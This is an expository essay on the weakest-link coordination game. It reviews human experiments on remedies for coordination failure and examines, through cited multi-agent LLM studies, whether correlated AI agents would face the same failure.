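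Small steps protected groups that started well, but they did not rescue the others. A group that failed in one round succeeded in the next less than 20 percent of the time. The benefit also faded quickly when the experimenters reshuffled everyone into new groups. In the first round after the reshuffle, 86 percent of players from the gradual schedule contributed, compared with 74 percent of the rest, but the difference disappeared one round later.

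### Growing a group from a pair

Weber kept the stakes constant and raised the number of players. His groups of 12 students used the 1990 game with every payoff 40 cents lower, so a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents. Only two of the 12 played in the first five or six rounds, while the others were paid a fixed amount to wait. The rest then joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. All 12 were playing by the last few of the 22 rounds.

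In nine groups that started as pairs, newcomers saw the minimum from every earlier round, and everyone knew they had seen it. The pairs did well, as pairs with fixed partners usually do. When the groups first reached 12 members, their minimums were 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The group at 4 soon fell to 1. The other five groups above 1 held a minimum of at least 3 for at least two rounds at full size, and three of them held 7. By contrast, Weber's five groups that started with 12 members all fell to 1.

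Even the groups that eventually failed stayed above 1 until they had at least nine members, and ordinary groups of that size had always collapsed.

In three more groups, newcomers waited in another room and did not know the earlier results. All three groups were below 7 by the time they had four members, and at 1 by the time they had eight. In each group, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round, so the decline was not caused by one careless newcomer.

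A record of success matters because it lets members choose 7 with less confidence in a newcomer. Players who start in a group of 12 need to be 94 percent sure of each of the 11 strangers before choosing 7 over 1. If a group of 11 has a long record of 7s, and each member is 99 percent sure of each of the other ten, then a member needs to be only about 55 percent sure of a twelfth person joining the group. That confidence is plausible if the newcomer has seen the record, but too optimistic otherwise, since only 31 percent of players in the large groups of 1990 opened with 7.

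These results come from a small number of groups, and the comparison of their minimums is only weakly significant when each group counts as one observation. Growth was also the main risk to coordination, since 24 of the 34 drops in the growing groups' minimums happened in rounds when somebody joined. In one group, members came to expect the minimum to drop by 1 with each arrival, and some lowered their choices in advance.

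Weber also describes an experiment in which a manager decided when to add people. All four managers added them too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two then started over, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7. Starting over can restore coordination in this way, but only if the organisation can tolerate shrinking.

### Choosing partners

In the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, players chose an effort from 1 to 7 and named the people they wanted to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed. Each player received the 1990 payoff, calculated using the lowest effort among that player's partners, multiplied by the share of the group the player interacted with. Refusing a partner therefore cost money, but it removed that person's effort from the calculation.

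This reduces the number of people a player has to trust from all the others to slightly more than half of them. In a group of eight, a player who chooses 7 with partners who all do the same earns $1.30 with seven partners and about 74 cents with four. Choosing 1 and interacting with everybody earns 70 cents, so a player who can identify four reliable partners does better by choosing 7 with them. In a group of 24, 13 reliable partners out of 23 are enough.

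Nine of the ten groups of eight that could choose their partners reached a minimum effort of 7 within ten rounds. In the tenth group, average effort stayed at 6 or above after that point. Of eight groups that could not choose partners, three reached 7 for a time and four sank to about 1. Riedl and colleagues report the same contrast in groups of 24: those with free choice of partners settled on 7, while those without it never coordinated efficiently. Partner choice is therefore the only remedy here with good results in groups of more than 12.

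Players rarely had to exclude anyone for long. They almost never refused a person whose last effort had at least matched their own (less than 1 percent of the time), but they refused their lowest-effort partner 39 percent of the time. Between 70 and 80 percent of the low-effort players who were shut out then raised their effort, and most kept asking to come back. From the ninth round on, at least 94 percent of possible pairs were interacting. Free choice of partners therefore led to large, high-effort groups rather than small cliques.

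Exclusion resembles a fine, but in about half of the cases in which players dropped a partner, their own earnings fell in the short run. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), found that partner choice helped even when exclusion made no material difference to the excluded person, so the threat of losing money can't be the whole explanation.

The outcome also contradicts stochastic stability. Riedl and colleagues proved that this theory predicts everyone will end up connected and choosing 1, whether or not they can choose partners. Players who could choose partners went to the opposite end of the scale. They were apparently willing to lose a little now to change what others did later, which the theory rules out.

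*Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* provides similar evidence from a stag hunt, where most players with fixed partners soon settled on the inefficient choice. However, the remedy works only if the task can go ahead without the excluded people, as when a team drops a slow co-author. An airline can't exclude its refuelling crew and still depart.

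### Competing for a place

An organisation can also select members before the work begins, for example by auctioning places. Under the 1990 rule, with payoffs in points instead of cents, a common effort of 5 earns each player 110 and a common effort of 6 earns 120. Someone who pays 112 for a place should expect a common effort of at least 6, and the other winners can infer the same from the price. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in 1993 that such an auction led groups to the best equilibrium under the median rule.

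Coordination is harder under the minimum rule. *Bidding with money or action plans* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016) had eight people compete for four places in the minimum-effort game and compared several ways of choosing the winners over 15 rounds.

| How the experimenters filled the four places | Average minimum effort |
|---|---|
| Fixed groups of four, no selection | 2.8 |
| Lottery | 3.1 |
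| Auction | 4.3 |
| Highest proposed efforts, which winners could revise | 5.3 |
| Highest proposed efforts, which bound the winners | 7.0 |

The improvement from the auction is only weakly significant, and the winners paid 112 points on average for places that earned them 91. The bidders seem to have been optimistic about the others, but not enough to choose 7 themselves.

Binding proposals worked almost perfectly because a candidate gains by proposing a higher number than the others. Suppose all eight candidates propose 1. Each has a 50% chance of a place worth 70 points, or 35 on average. A candidate who proposes 2 instead is certain of a place and earns 60, even though the group's minimum is still 1. The same is true at every level up to 6, where proposing 7 raises a candidate's average earnings from 60 to 110. Getting a place is worth more than the points lost to extra effort, so candidates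 need no confidence in each other. However, the method needs spare candidates and somebody able to enforce the proposals.

When winners could revise their proposals, all eight candidates in all five groups proposed an effort of 7 in every round. Two groups then kept to that level, while the other three chose lower and more erratic efforts. Candidates were now using their proposals to win a place, much as Aumann's argument would suggest.

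### Limiting who depends on whom

An organisation can also change whose effort counts towards whose pay. Suppose six workers stand in a line and each worker's pay depends only on their own effort and that of the people before them. The first worker depends on nobody and does best by choosing an effort of 7. The second can expect this and should also choose 7, and so on down the line. The only equilibrium is the best one, where everyone chooses 7, so workers' doubts about each other can't lead them to a worse equilibrium.

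The argument fails if the first worker also depends on the last, so that the line forms a loop. One worker's low effort can then lead each of the others to lower theirs in turn, which gives the worker who started it a reason to go lower still. Every common effort level is then an equilibrium again.

Laboratory groups of six behaved accordingly. When each player depended on everyone earlier in the line, the average choice in the tenth and last round was 6.7 out of 7. With one extra link, from the last player back to the first, the average was 2.1. The extra link made less difference when there were fewer links overall. When each player depended only on the one before, the average was 6.5 in an open line and 4.9 in a closed ring.

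In a ring, each player has to trust only one other person, so the confidence required does not rise with group size. Rings of two, three, four and six players did not differ significantly in their final choices. Two groups of 12 in an open line also did well. Everyone in them chose 7 by the end, although each later member depended on all the earlier ones.

A line like this is possible only if an organisation can pay early workers for their own part regardless of what happens later. The work must also flow in one direction, which rules out tasks where early workers need something back from later ones.

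### How the measures compare

| Measure | Group size tested | Prevents or rescues | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bonus | 4 | Rescues | 15 of 38 stuck firms recovered fully; 11 stayed at zero | Workers need to see one another's efforts |
| Stakes raised in steps | 4 | Prevents | 11 of 18 groups succeeded at the high stake, against 3 of 18 that started there | Groups that fail early rarely recover |
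| Slow growth with a visible history | 2, growing to 12 | Prevents | 5 of 9 groups held a minimum of 3 or more at full size, 3 of them at 7 | Each arrival can lower the minimum |
| Choice of partners | 8 and 24 | Prevents | 9 of 10 groups of eight reached a minimum of 7 | The task must be able to go ahead without those excluded |
| Auction for places | 4, chosen from 8 | Prevents | Average minimum of 4.3, against 2.8 without selection | Winners paid more than they earned |
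| Binding effort proposals | 4, chosen from 8 | Prevents | Average minimum of 7.0, against 2.8 without selection | Needs spare candidates and enforcement |
| Dependence in one direction | 6 and 12 | Prevents | Average final choice of 6.7 in groups of six, against 2.1 with one link closing the loop | The work must flow one way |

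## Does the human result carry over to AI agents?

The players whose groups sank to low effort were students choosing numbers for a few dollars, mostly in groups of 16 or fewer. To conclude that a thousand AI agents would do the same, we need four premises:

1. The deployment rewards joint effort only if nearly every agent delivers.
2. Each agent is unsure what the others will do.
3. Agents respond to that risk by playing safe.
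4. Nothing in the deployment removes the uncertainty.

If all four hold, adding agents should make the safe but worse outcome more likely. If one of them fails, a large group may still do badly, but for a different reason.

Suppose forty suppliers share an ordering system, and each uses its own AI agent. The system can switch to a better data format only if all forty agents convert their records on the same night. If any agent doesn't convert, those that do waste their budgets. The agents run on different models and can't exchange messages. Each has instructions not to spend money without a good prospect of a return, and nobody has authority over all of them. This deployment satisfies all four premises, but a different arrangement can violate any of them.

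| Premise | A deployment in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Nearly every agent must deliver | Agents search separate files for bugs, and each bug they find is useful on its own |
| Agents are unsure about the others | All the agents run one model on identical instructions, with settings that always give the same output, and they know this |
| Agents play safe | Every owner has told its agent to convert, whatever it expects the others to do |
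| Nothing removes the uncertainty | A central program collects a binding commitment from every agent before any of them spends money |

### How many agents have to deliver

Many current uses of AI agents don't resemble a weakest-link game. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents, running on the company's Mythos Preview model, that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared a forum. They found 266 flaws. An agent that missed a flaw did not directly spoil the other agents' work.

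Voting also protects a group from its weakest member. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read web pages about chemicals and list the official hazard statements. They kept a statement only if a majority of the models reported it. For chemicals with several statements, the individual models failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs, while the vote failed in 1 of 70. If the task had needed all three models to be right, it would have failed in at least 30 runs.

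Pipelines, in which each agent works on the previous agent's output, come closer to the premise. *PublicAgent* (2025) tests a system that answers questions from public data. The system produced nothing meaningful without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, but removing the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report only made the answers worse. The weakest-link calculation therefore includes only the agents whose failure no other agent can make up for.

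### Copies of one model

The arithmetic of group size assumed that players choose independently. That is reasonable for students who can't talk to each other, but copies of one model share all their training, and with the same instructions they may well choose alike. Suppose that with probability r all the agents make the same draw, as if one of them chose for everybody, and that otherwise each chooses independently. If each agent chooses 7 with probability q, the chance that all the others in a group of n choose 7 is

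P = r × q + (1 − r) × q^(n − 1)

Under the 1990 payoffs, an agent choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if P is at least one half. With 1,000 agents, q = 0.95 and r = 0.6, the first term is 0.57 and the second is practically zero, so P is about 0.57. Choosing 7 then earns 78 cents on average, while choosing 1 earns 70 cents. If the agents chose independently, choosing 7 would earn only 10 cents. The table shows P for other cases, also with q = 0.95.

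| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Adding agents beyond about 100 makes almost no difference. In groups that large, high effort is worthwhile if r × q is above one half, so with q = 0.95, r must be above 0.53. In a group of 15 with the same q, an r of 0.03 is enough.

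An agent might also treat its own choice as evidence about its copies. Given that it chooses 7, the chance that all the others choose 7 too is 0.60 instead of 0.57. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should count such evidence when its choice does not cause the others' choices, but here 7 is the better choice either way.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models playing a prisoner's dilemma how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. Six went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect.

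### Where likeness stops helping

P can never be higher than q. If a model chooses 7 only 40 percent of the time, P can't reach the required one half, however similar the copies are. Even perfectly correlated copies would all choose 1 in 60 percent of cases. Correlation replaces many separate chances of failure with one shared chance, so it helps only if that shared chance is small.

A single agent running a different model can also undo the benefit. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 agents are copies as before, and the last one chooses 7 with probability 0.8, independently of them. For each copy, the chance that everyone else chooses 7 drops from 0.57 to 0.46, so 7 is no longer worth choosing.

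The formula also assumes that agents making the same draw agree perfectly. Tunctürk and colleagues use a different model of correlation, taken from reliability engineering, in which a shared cause produces some failures and the rest occur separately in each agent. Suppose each agent still chooses 7 with probability 0.95, and a shared cause accounts for 60 percent of the failures. P is then about 0.72 for 15 agents, 0.12 for 100 and practically zero for 1,000, because 999 agents must all avoid a separate failure, and each has a 2 percent chance of one. Similarity can therefore keep a very large group coordinated only if the copies are often unanimous, not just very similar.

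Measures of similarity between pairs can therefore mislead. In the theory that Kundu and colleagues propose, each other player follows an agent's change of strategy with probability b, and the guarantee of a good outcome depends on b^(n − 1), as in the confidence formula. A similarity of 95 percent therefore gives strong protection to a pair but almost none to a thousand agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a standard statistical correction that counts 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.6 as about 1.7 independent ones. This correction is right for an average of their answers, but in a weakest-link task it would make the group look as safe as a pair, where P is 0.95. The same-draw formula gives the group a P of 0.57.

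### How alike agents are in practice

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of four and had each decide separately whether to participate. The group did best when the share participating was close to a target of one third. Each agent's prompt included a long random identifier of the kind software uses to label records.

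When each agent had its own code, the results were close to what independent choices would produce. When all four agents had the same code, 91 percent of groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88 percent of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent choices. The models behaved as if they read the code as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the range. In the same-draw formula, these rates correspond to an r of roughly 0.85 to 0.9.

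That value depends on the inputs as well as the model. With identical prompts and no code, groups running GPT-6 Sol were unanimous 39 percent of the time, not far above the 33 percent expected by chance. Agents handling different parts of a project see different inputs, so their choices may be much less similar than you would expect from their shared model.

Groups of four are also too small to show whether the agents all made exactly the same draw. If each agent departed from a common answer 2.3 percent of the time, 91 percent of groups of four would still be unanimous, but a group of 1,000 would contain about 23 dissenters.

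Agents can also predict each other's choices by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out enough that everyone expects everyone else to choose it. For *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. The table shows how often two randomly chosen answers matched.

| Who answered | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
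|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models chose the number 1 about 6 percent of the time when matching earned no reward and 79 percent of the time when it did, so they weren't only repeating their habits. Telling them that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average.

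A 72 percent agreement rate is high for two copies, but a large group would all agree much less often. If the rate means that each copy gives the most common answer about 85 percent of the time, ten copies would all give it only about 20 percent of the time.

Models also coordinate less well when the focal point depends on culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gave more than 20 models questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often coordinated as well as the people did, or better. But when the options were Saturday night and four other times of the week, people trying to pick the same answer overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split mainly between two answers. Nearly all the models chose Saturday night when told to choose as someone from Nottingham would. Longer reasoning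 did not help, and often ended in an arbitrary rule such as choosing the first option listed.

In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small experiment, five models from different companies tried to give the same answer to each of 75 prompts. All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, but across all the prompts they achieved only about 43 percent of the possible matches. The best model matched 1.84 of the other four on average.

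None of these matching tasks has a safe option, so they show how well agents predict each other but not whether they would take a risk on that prediction. When no option stands out, agents can be as unsure as people. The ten-agent groups in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) had to reach a target number together and received feedback only on the group's result. One agent reasoned, "Perhaps the other players guess is changing. But no information." Some agents assumed that the others would not change their guesses, and some never settled on an answer.

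### Matching and spreading out

If two agents earn a reward for matching, their chance of earning it is the rate at which they agree. If they earn it for differing, their chance is one minus that rate. Identical copies that always give the same output therefore always succeed at matching tasks and always fail at tasks that require them to differ.

Anthropic reports an experiment in which agents built a game together. Thirty agents running the same model started at the same time, and each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. The agents were too alike to reliably choose different names, but they would also have failed a task that required all thirty to choose the same one.

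In another of the company's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that asked for service 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is weaker evidence about the effect of similarity than the branch names, because asking more often may benefit each agent whatever the others do, so a more varied group might have flooded the queue too. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than in these experiments, since they will have different contexts and won't all run its models.

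Comparisons between tasks support the same distinction. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models only that the other players were running the same model. In two-player games, several of the smaller models did well when they had to match but came close to the worst possible result when they had to differ. The two strongest models did well at both. The experimenters also ran a matching game between two teams, with four to six agents in all, but left out the two strongest models because of the cost. Eight of the other eleven did worse than an equilibrium benchmark. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, agents that had to share a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple rules.

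Mixing models therefore suits some tasks better than others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends it to stop agents from making the same mistakes, and cites a finding that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Mixing makes a vote more trustworthy, but in a weakest-link task it adds independent ways to fail. It is uncertain how often shared mistakes cause trouble outside experiments, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

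### Caution, ability and control

Experiments such as the ten-agent weakest-link game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* can test whether AI agents play safe when they are unsure. But the answer should depend heavily on what their owners tell them to pursue. By the earlier calculation, an agent that cares about the total earnings of 1,000 agents, not just its own, needs P to be only 0.0005 to choose 7 over 1. If q is 0.95, even an r of 0.001 would be enough.

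AI agents can also lower the minimum by mistake, not just out of caution. A student who decided on 7 could simply choose it, but an agent may try to convert its records and make errors. If agents make such errors independently 5 percent of the time, a large weakest-link project fails as surely as if 5 percent of them played safe. Reassuring the agents about each other would not prevent these failures, because the project needs better agents, checks or spares.

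The assumption that nothing removes the uncertainty is least plausible when one company runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from one where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules and one where agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A single owner can assign roles, set the format of the messages agents pass on and check the final result against the original task. It can also run the same group many times and measure how often all the agents deliver, which the students could not do before choosing.

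However, a company may wrongly think it controls the whole system. If a supplier or customer starts using an agent to deal with the company's agents, the group includes an agent the company doesn't control. Where nobody is in charge, Anthropic suggests a central forum in which agents can agree on common rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

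### What the human record predicts

The human experiments give predictions for AI agents that satisfy the four premises. These predictions assume the 1990 payoffs, repeated rounds with the same agents, and no messages between agents, except where the table lists different conditions.

| Change | What happened with people | Prediction for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Groups grow from two members to six | The share with a minimum of 7 fell from 86 percent to zero | Most pairs reach high effort and most groups of six do not |
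| Payoffs depend on the median, not the minimum | Groups stayed near their first-round median | Larger groups do little or no worse than small ones |
| Effort becomes free, then costly again | Most players chose 7 at once, then went back to 1 | Effort rises at once and later falls back |
| A large group at the lowest effort keeps playing | It did not recover unaided | Extra rounds alone do not raise the minimum |
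| A successful pair adds members who can see its record | Some groups held high effort at 12 members | These groups do better than groups that start at full size |

The correlation formula predicts that replacing some copies of a model with different models, or giving the copies different inputs, will lower the success rate in weakest-link tasks and raise it in tasks where agents need to spread out. We can't get this prediction from the human data.

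Performance might decline even faster with size in AI groups than in human ones. In a number-guessing task in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), both human and AI groups did worse as they grew, and the effect was often larger for AI agents. Some people kept the same guess throughout a game, and more did so in larger groups, which left the other players fewer changing guesses to adjust to. No AI agent did this. The task had no safe option, so the result concerns how steadily players guess and doesn't measure how cautious they are.

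Testing much larger groups requires different payoffs, since groups of 15 students had already reached the lowest possible effort. If effort costs 1 cent a unit instead of 10, the potential-function condition favours high effort in groups smaller than 20 and low effort in larger ones. An experimenter could test groups above and below that size, some made up of copies of one model and others of a mixture of models. If only the mixed groups collapse above 20, the copies probably avoided collapse because they are alike. If neither kind of group does worse as it grows, even at 10 cents a unit, the human result does not carry over to those agents.

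## AI agents choosing between a safe and a risky option

Experimenters have tested AI agents in several games where agents gain a lot by contributing together but lose by contributing alone. Agents may fail to cooperate because they doubt the others, because the model habitually picks one option, or because of how the prompt describes the task. Changing the payoffs or the wording can help distinguish these causes. An agent that doubts the others should contribute more readily when it would lose less by contributing alone. A habitual choice stays the same when the payoffs change. If the wording matters, choices change when the prompt is reworded and the payoffs are kept the same. Successful groups need the same tests, because agents can reach the best outcome without weighing the risk.

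### The weakest-link game

The closest match to the 1990 experiment is the ten-player game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. The paper tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of the same model played five rounds, with 50 repetitions per model. The copies were split into two groups of five, but the lowest effort among all ten set everyone's payoff. The paper describes an optional discussion within each group but does not report whether the standard games included it, so the agents may have exchanged messages.

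In 64 percent of cases, average effort was at least 8 out of 10, which is within 20 percent of the best outcome. Human groups of this size had usually fallen to the lowest effort by the fifth round. However, payoffs depend on the minimum effort, not the average. If nine agents choose 9 and one chooses 0, the average is 8.1 and the game counts as a near success, although the nine agents lose 9 points each.

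Three small models, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B, did keep the minimum high, with average efforts between 9.9 and 10. When ten agents average 9.9, their total effort is only one unit below the maximum each round, so the lowest effort must have averaged at least 9. But the same models also chose high numbers in other games. In one, ten players had to put 100 tokens into a fund over ten rounds, or about one token each per round, and these models put in 8.7 to 9.8. No sensible goal explains giving so much more than the target required, so their success in the weakest-link game looks like a general tendency to choose large numbers.

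Three larger models (OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4) gave between 1.0 and 2.1 tokens per round to the fund, close to the required amount. In the weakest-link game, their average efforts ranged from 6.1 to 9.5. These models were evidently responding to the rules, and their lower efforts may reflect some doubt about what the others would do. An experimenter could test this by reducing the penalty for effort and seeing whether the models raise it.

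The prompt may also have helped the AI agents coordinate. It told every agent that "the best outcome for everyone is if all players choose 10", but that this required trust. Students in the 1990 experiment received no such advice. A similar message on paper greatly helped the human groups that Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit studied. The AI experiment also tested a second wording and found no credible difference, but that wording also described the challenge as coordinating on high effort, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would do if given only the payoff rule.

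The same models then did scientific work in teams. Four teams of two or three agents, sharing one budget, worked in sequence to analyse a dataset, build a model, evaluate it and write a report. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness on scales from 0 to 1. A model whose weakest-link effort was one standard deviation higher produced reports that scored 0.019 higher for accuracy, but 0.039 lower for quality and 0.096 lower for completeness.

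High effort in the game was therefore a weak and mixed predictor of good teamwork. The result for completeness also disappeared when the researchers estimated the models' behavior in the games separately from their results in the teams. Reports were no more complete when the shared budget was larger, which is evidence against the explanation that hard-working agents used it up before anyone could finish the report. The teams also faced a different problem from the players, because a writing agent can read what the earlier teams have produced and so has less need to guess whether they will do their part.

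### Stag hunts

Ten AI agents can succeed in a stag hunt that needs all of them. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran this game for 20 rounds with ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. Each agent earned 20 if all ten hunted stag, 12 for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting stag if any other agent did not. An agent should therefore hunt stag only if it is at least 60 percent sure that all nine others will, which means being about 94.5 percent sure of each one if they choose independently. The agents could not send messages, but they still managed to hunt stag together almost regardless of how much they could see of one another's past choices.

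This result is evidence against the simple forecast that ten agents must fail where two succeed, but it comes from one small model, and all ten copies had the same prompt. Copies that nearly always hunt stag are reliable partners, whether they do so because they trust one another or because the model usually picks the cooperative option. Raising the value of a hare from 12 to 19 would help distinguish these explanations. Hunting stag would then make sense for an agent only if it were more than 99 percent sure that each of the others would do the same. If the whole group kept hunting stag after a few failures, the reason would be habit rather than trust.

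*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reported the opposite result in a four-player stag hunt, where groups that mixed different models never succeeded without messages. Mixing models adds independent chances of failure, as the correlation formula predicts. The prompt was also less encouraging, because it included an instruction to analyse "the risk of coordination failure" before choosing. Either difference could explain the result, as could the choice of models.

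Pairs of AI agents do not reliably take the risky option in a stag hunt, even when the payoffs favor it. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities earned 5 each if both took the risk and 1 each if both played safe. If only one took the risk, it earned nothing and its partner earned 3. With these payoffs, the risky option is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and it has the higher expected payoff whenever the partner is more than one third likely to choose it. Yet the agents chose it only 53 percent of the time. Agents with a "Feeling" personality chose it significantly more often than those with a "Thinking" personality, although both faced the same payoffs, so the difference came from wording.

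*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the widest comparison of developers and model generations, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Two of the games are stag hunts, which two players play for ten rounds. In the standard version, each player earns 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter earns nothing. In the riskier version, each earns 5 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare, while a lone hare hunter earns 4 and the stag hunter again earns nothing. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff in a round only if a player is at least 67 percent sure that the other will hunt stag in the standard version, or 75 percent sure in the riskier one.

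Affonso found similar coordination rates for all the models, between 62 and 85 percent. The rate is the share of rounds in which two players made matching choices, so it does not show how often they both hunted stag rather than both hunting hare. It also pools the stag hunts with four other games. One of these is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by differing, so a high rate in that game does not mean that both players succeeded.

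Models differed far more in a separate set of ten games, most of them prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time. These rates aren't fully comparable because Claude Opus 4.6 and the other leading models faced only fixed strategies, while cheaper models such as GPT-5 Nano also played each other. Among the cheaper models alone, cooperation rates still ranged from 1.5 to 56.8 percent.

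Cooperation rates also changed between generations of the same developer's models. They fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. These figures come from games in which doubt about the other player is usually not the main problem, so they don't measure how often the models would hunt stag. But they suggest that a stag hunt result for one model may not hold for its successor.

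Groups do better when agents choose in turn and the task can succeed despite a few failures. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in stag hunts with two, three or five agents, all copies of the same model. Hunting stag earned an agent 4 if enough agents did it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always earned 2. Each agent announced its choice before the next one chose. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded 97 percent of the time even though the experimenters secretly reversed one agent's choice.

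| Experiment | Stag hunters needed | Chance of success that justifies the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilami and Heydari | 10 of 10 | 0.60 | Good outcome under almost every condition |
| Affonso | 2 of 2 | 0.67 or 0.75 | Matching choices 62–85% of the time, pooled over six games |
| *NetworkGames* | 2 of 2 | 0.33 | Agents took the risk 53% of the time |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 97% success with one choice reversed |

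Agents needed the least confidence to take the risk in *NetworkGames*, but they did not take it most readily there, so doubt alone does not explain these results. The experiments also differ in models and prompts, and those differences seem to matter at least as much as the level of risk.

### Investors who may withdraw

The best evidence of real strategic uncertainty among AI agents comes from finance. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors choose between redeeming their mutual fund shares and waiting for the fund's project to pay off. The more investors redeem, the less the others gain by staying. Everyone should redeem if the project is weak enough and stay if it is strong enough. In between, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone stays and one in which everyone redeems.

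The experimenters compared LLM investors with Q-learning investors. A Q-learning program learns by trial and error: it estimates what each action earns, updates the estimate after each attempt and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. Both kinds of investor behaved correctly when the project was clearly weak or clearly strong. When the project's strength was in the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from staying to redeeming at about the same point, which matched the risk-dominant equilibrium, but some LLM investors redeemed while others stayed.

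Anand and colleagues trace this split to different beliefs. The LLM investors had identical prompts, but their written reasoning contained different predictions about the others, and each investor's choice made sense given its own prediction. Written reasoning is not a perfect record of why a model made a choice, but this pattern is what we would expect from strategic uncertainty. It also shows that copies of one model do not always choose alike. The investors failed to coordinate on either of the two equilibria, in which all of them redeem or none do.

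Giving each LLM investor a slightly different private signal about the project made their decisions more consistent. They redeemed when their signal was below a cut-off close to the one that global games theory predicts. Less precise information improved coordination because it gave the investors a common basis for predicting each other. They may also have recognised the problem and applied a solution learned in training, since the theory has a large published literature.

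In another version, the project could default, but the average return for staying was the same as before. The LLM investors reasoned about averages and hardly changed their behavior, but the Q-learners redeemed far too often, even when the project was strong and everyone redeeming was not an equilibrium. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an action after a bad experience and so never finds out that it was usually good.

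Suppose redeeming always earns 1, while staying earns 2 with 60 percent probability and nothing otherwise. Staying earns more on average (1.2), but 40 percent of learners will get nothing the first time they stay. If they judge only by that experience, they switch to redeeming, where they earn a steady 1 and learn nothing more about staying. In a fund, their withdrawals also reduce what the remaining investors earn, so those investors have bad experiences too.

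Reassurance about what other agents will do would have little effect on an agent that has learned by trial and error to avoid the risky option, because it doesn't model their intentions. It needs more trials of the risky option. Companies that train agents this way on shared tasks could produce the same caution without any agent reasoning about the others.

### Agents that ignore the stakes

An agent that weighs risk should behave differently when failure has worse consequences. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what everyone gave. Players cannot send messages. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all their remaining units with probability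 p.

An equal share of the target is 20 units each. To see when it is worth giving, suppose that each player gives either 20 or nothing over the whole game. A player who gives keeps 20 if all the others give, and 20 × (1 − p) on average if the target is missed. A player who gives nothing causes the group to miss the target and keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. Giving is therefore better if the chance that all five others give is at least

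(1 − p)/p

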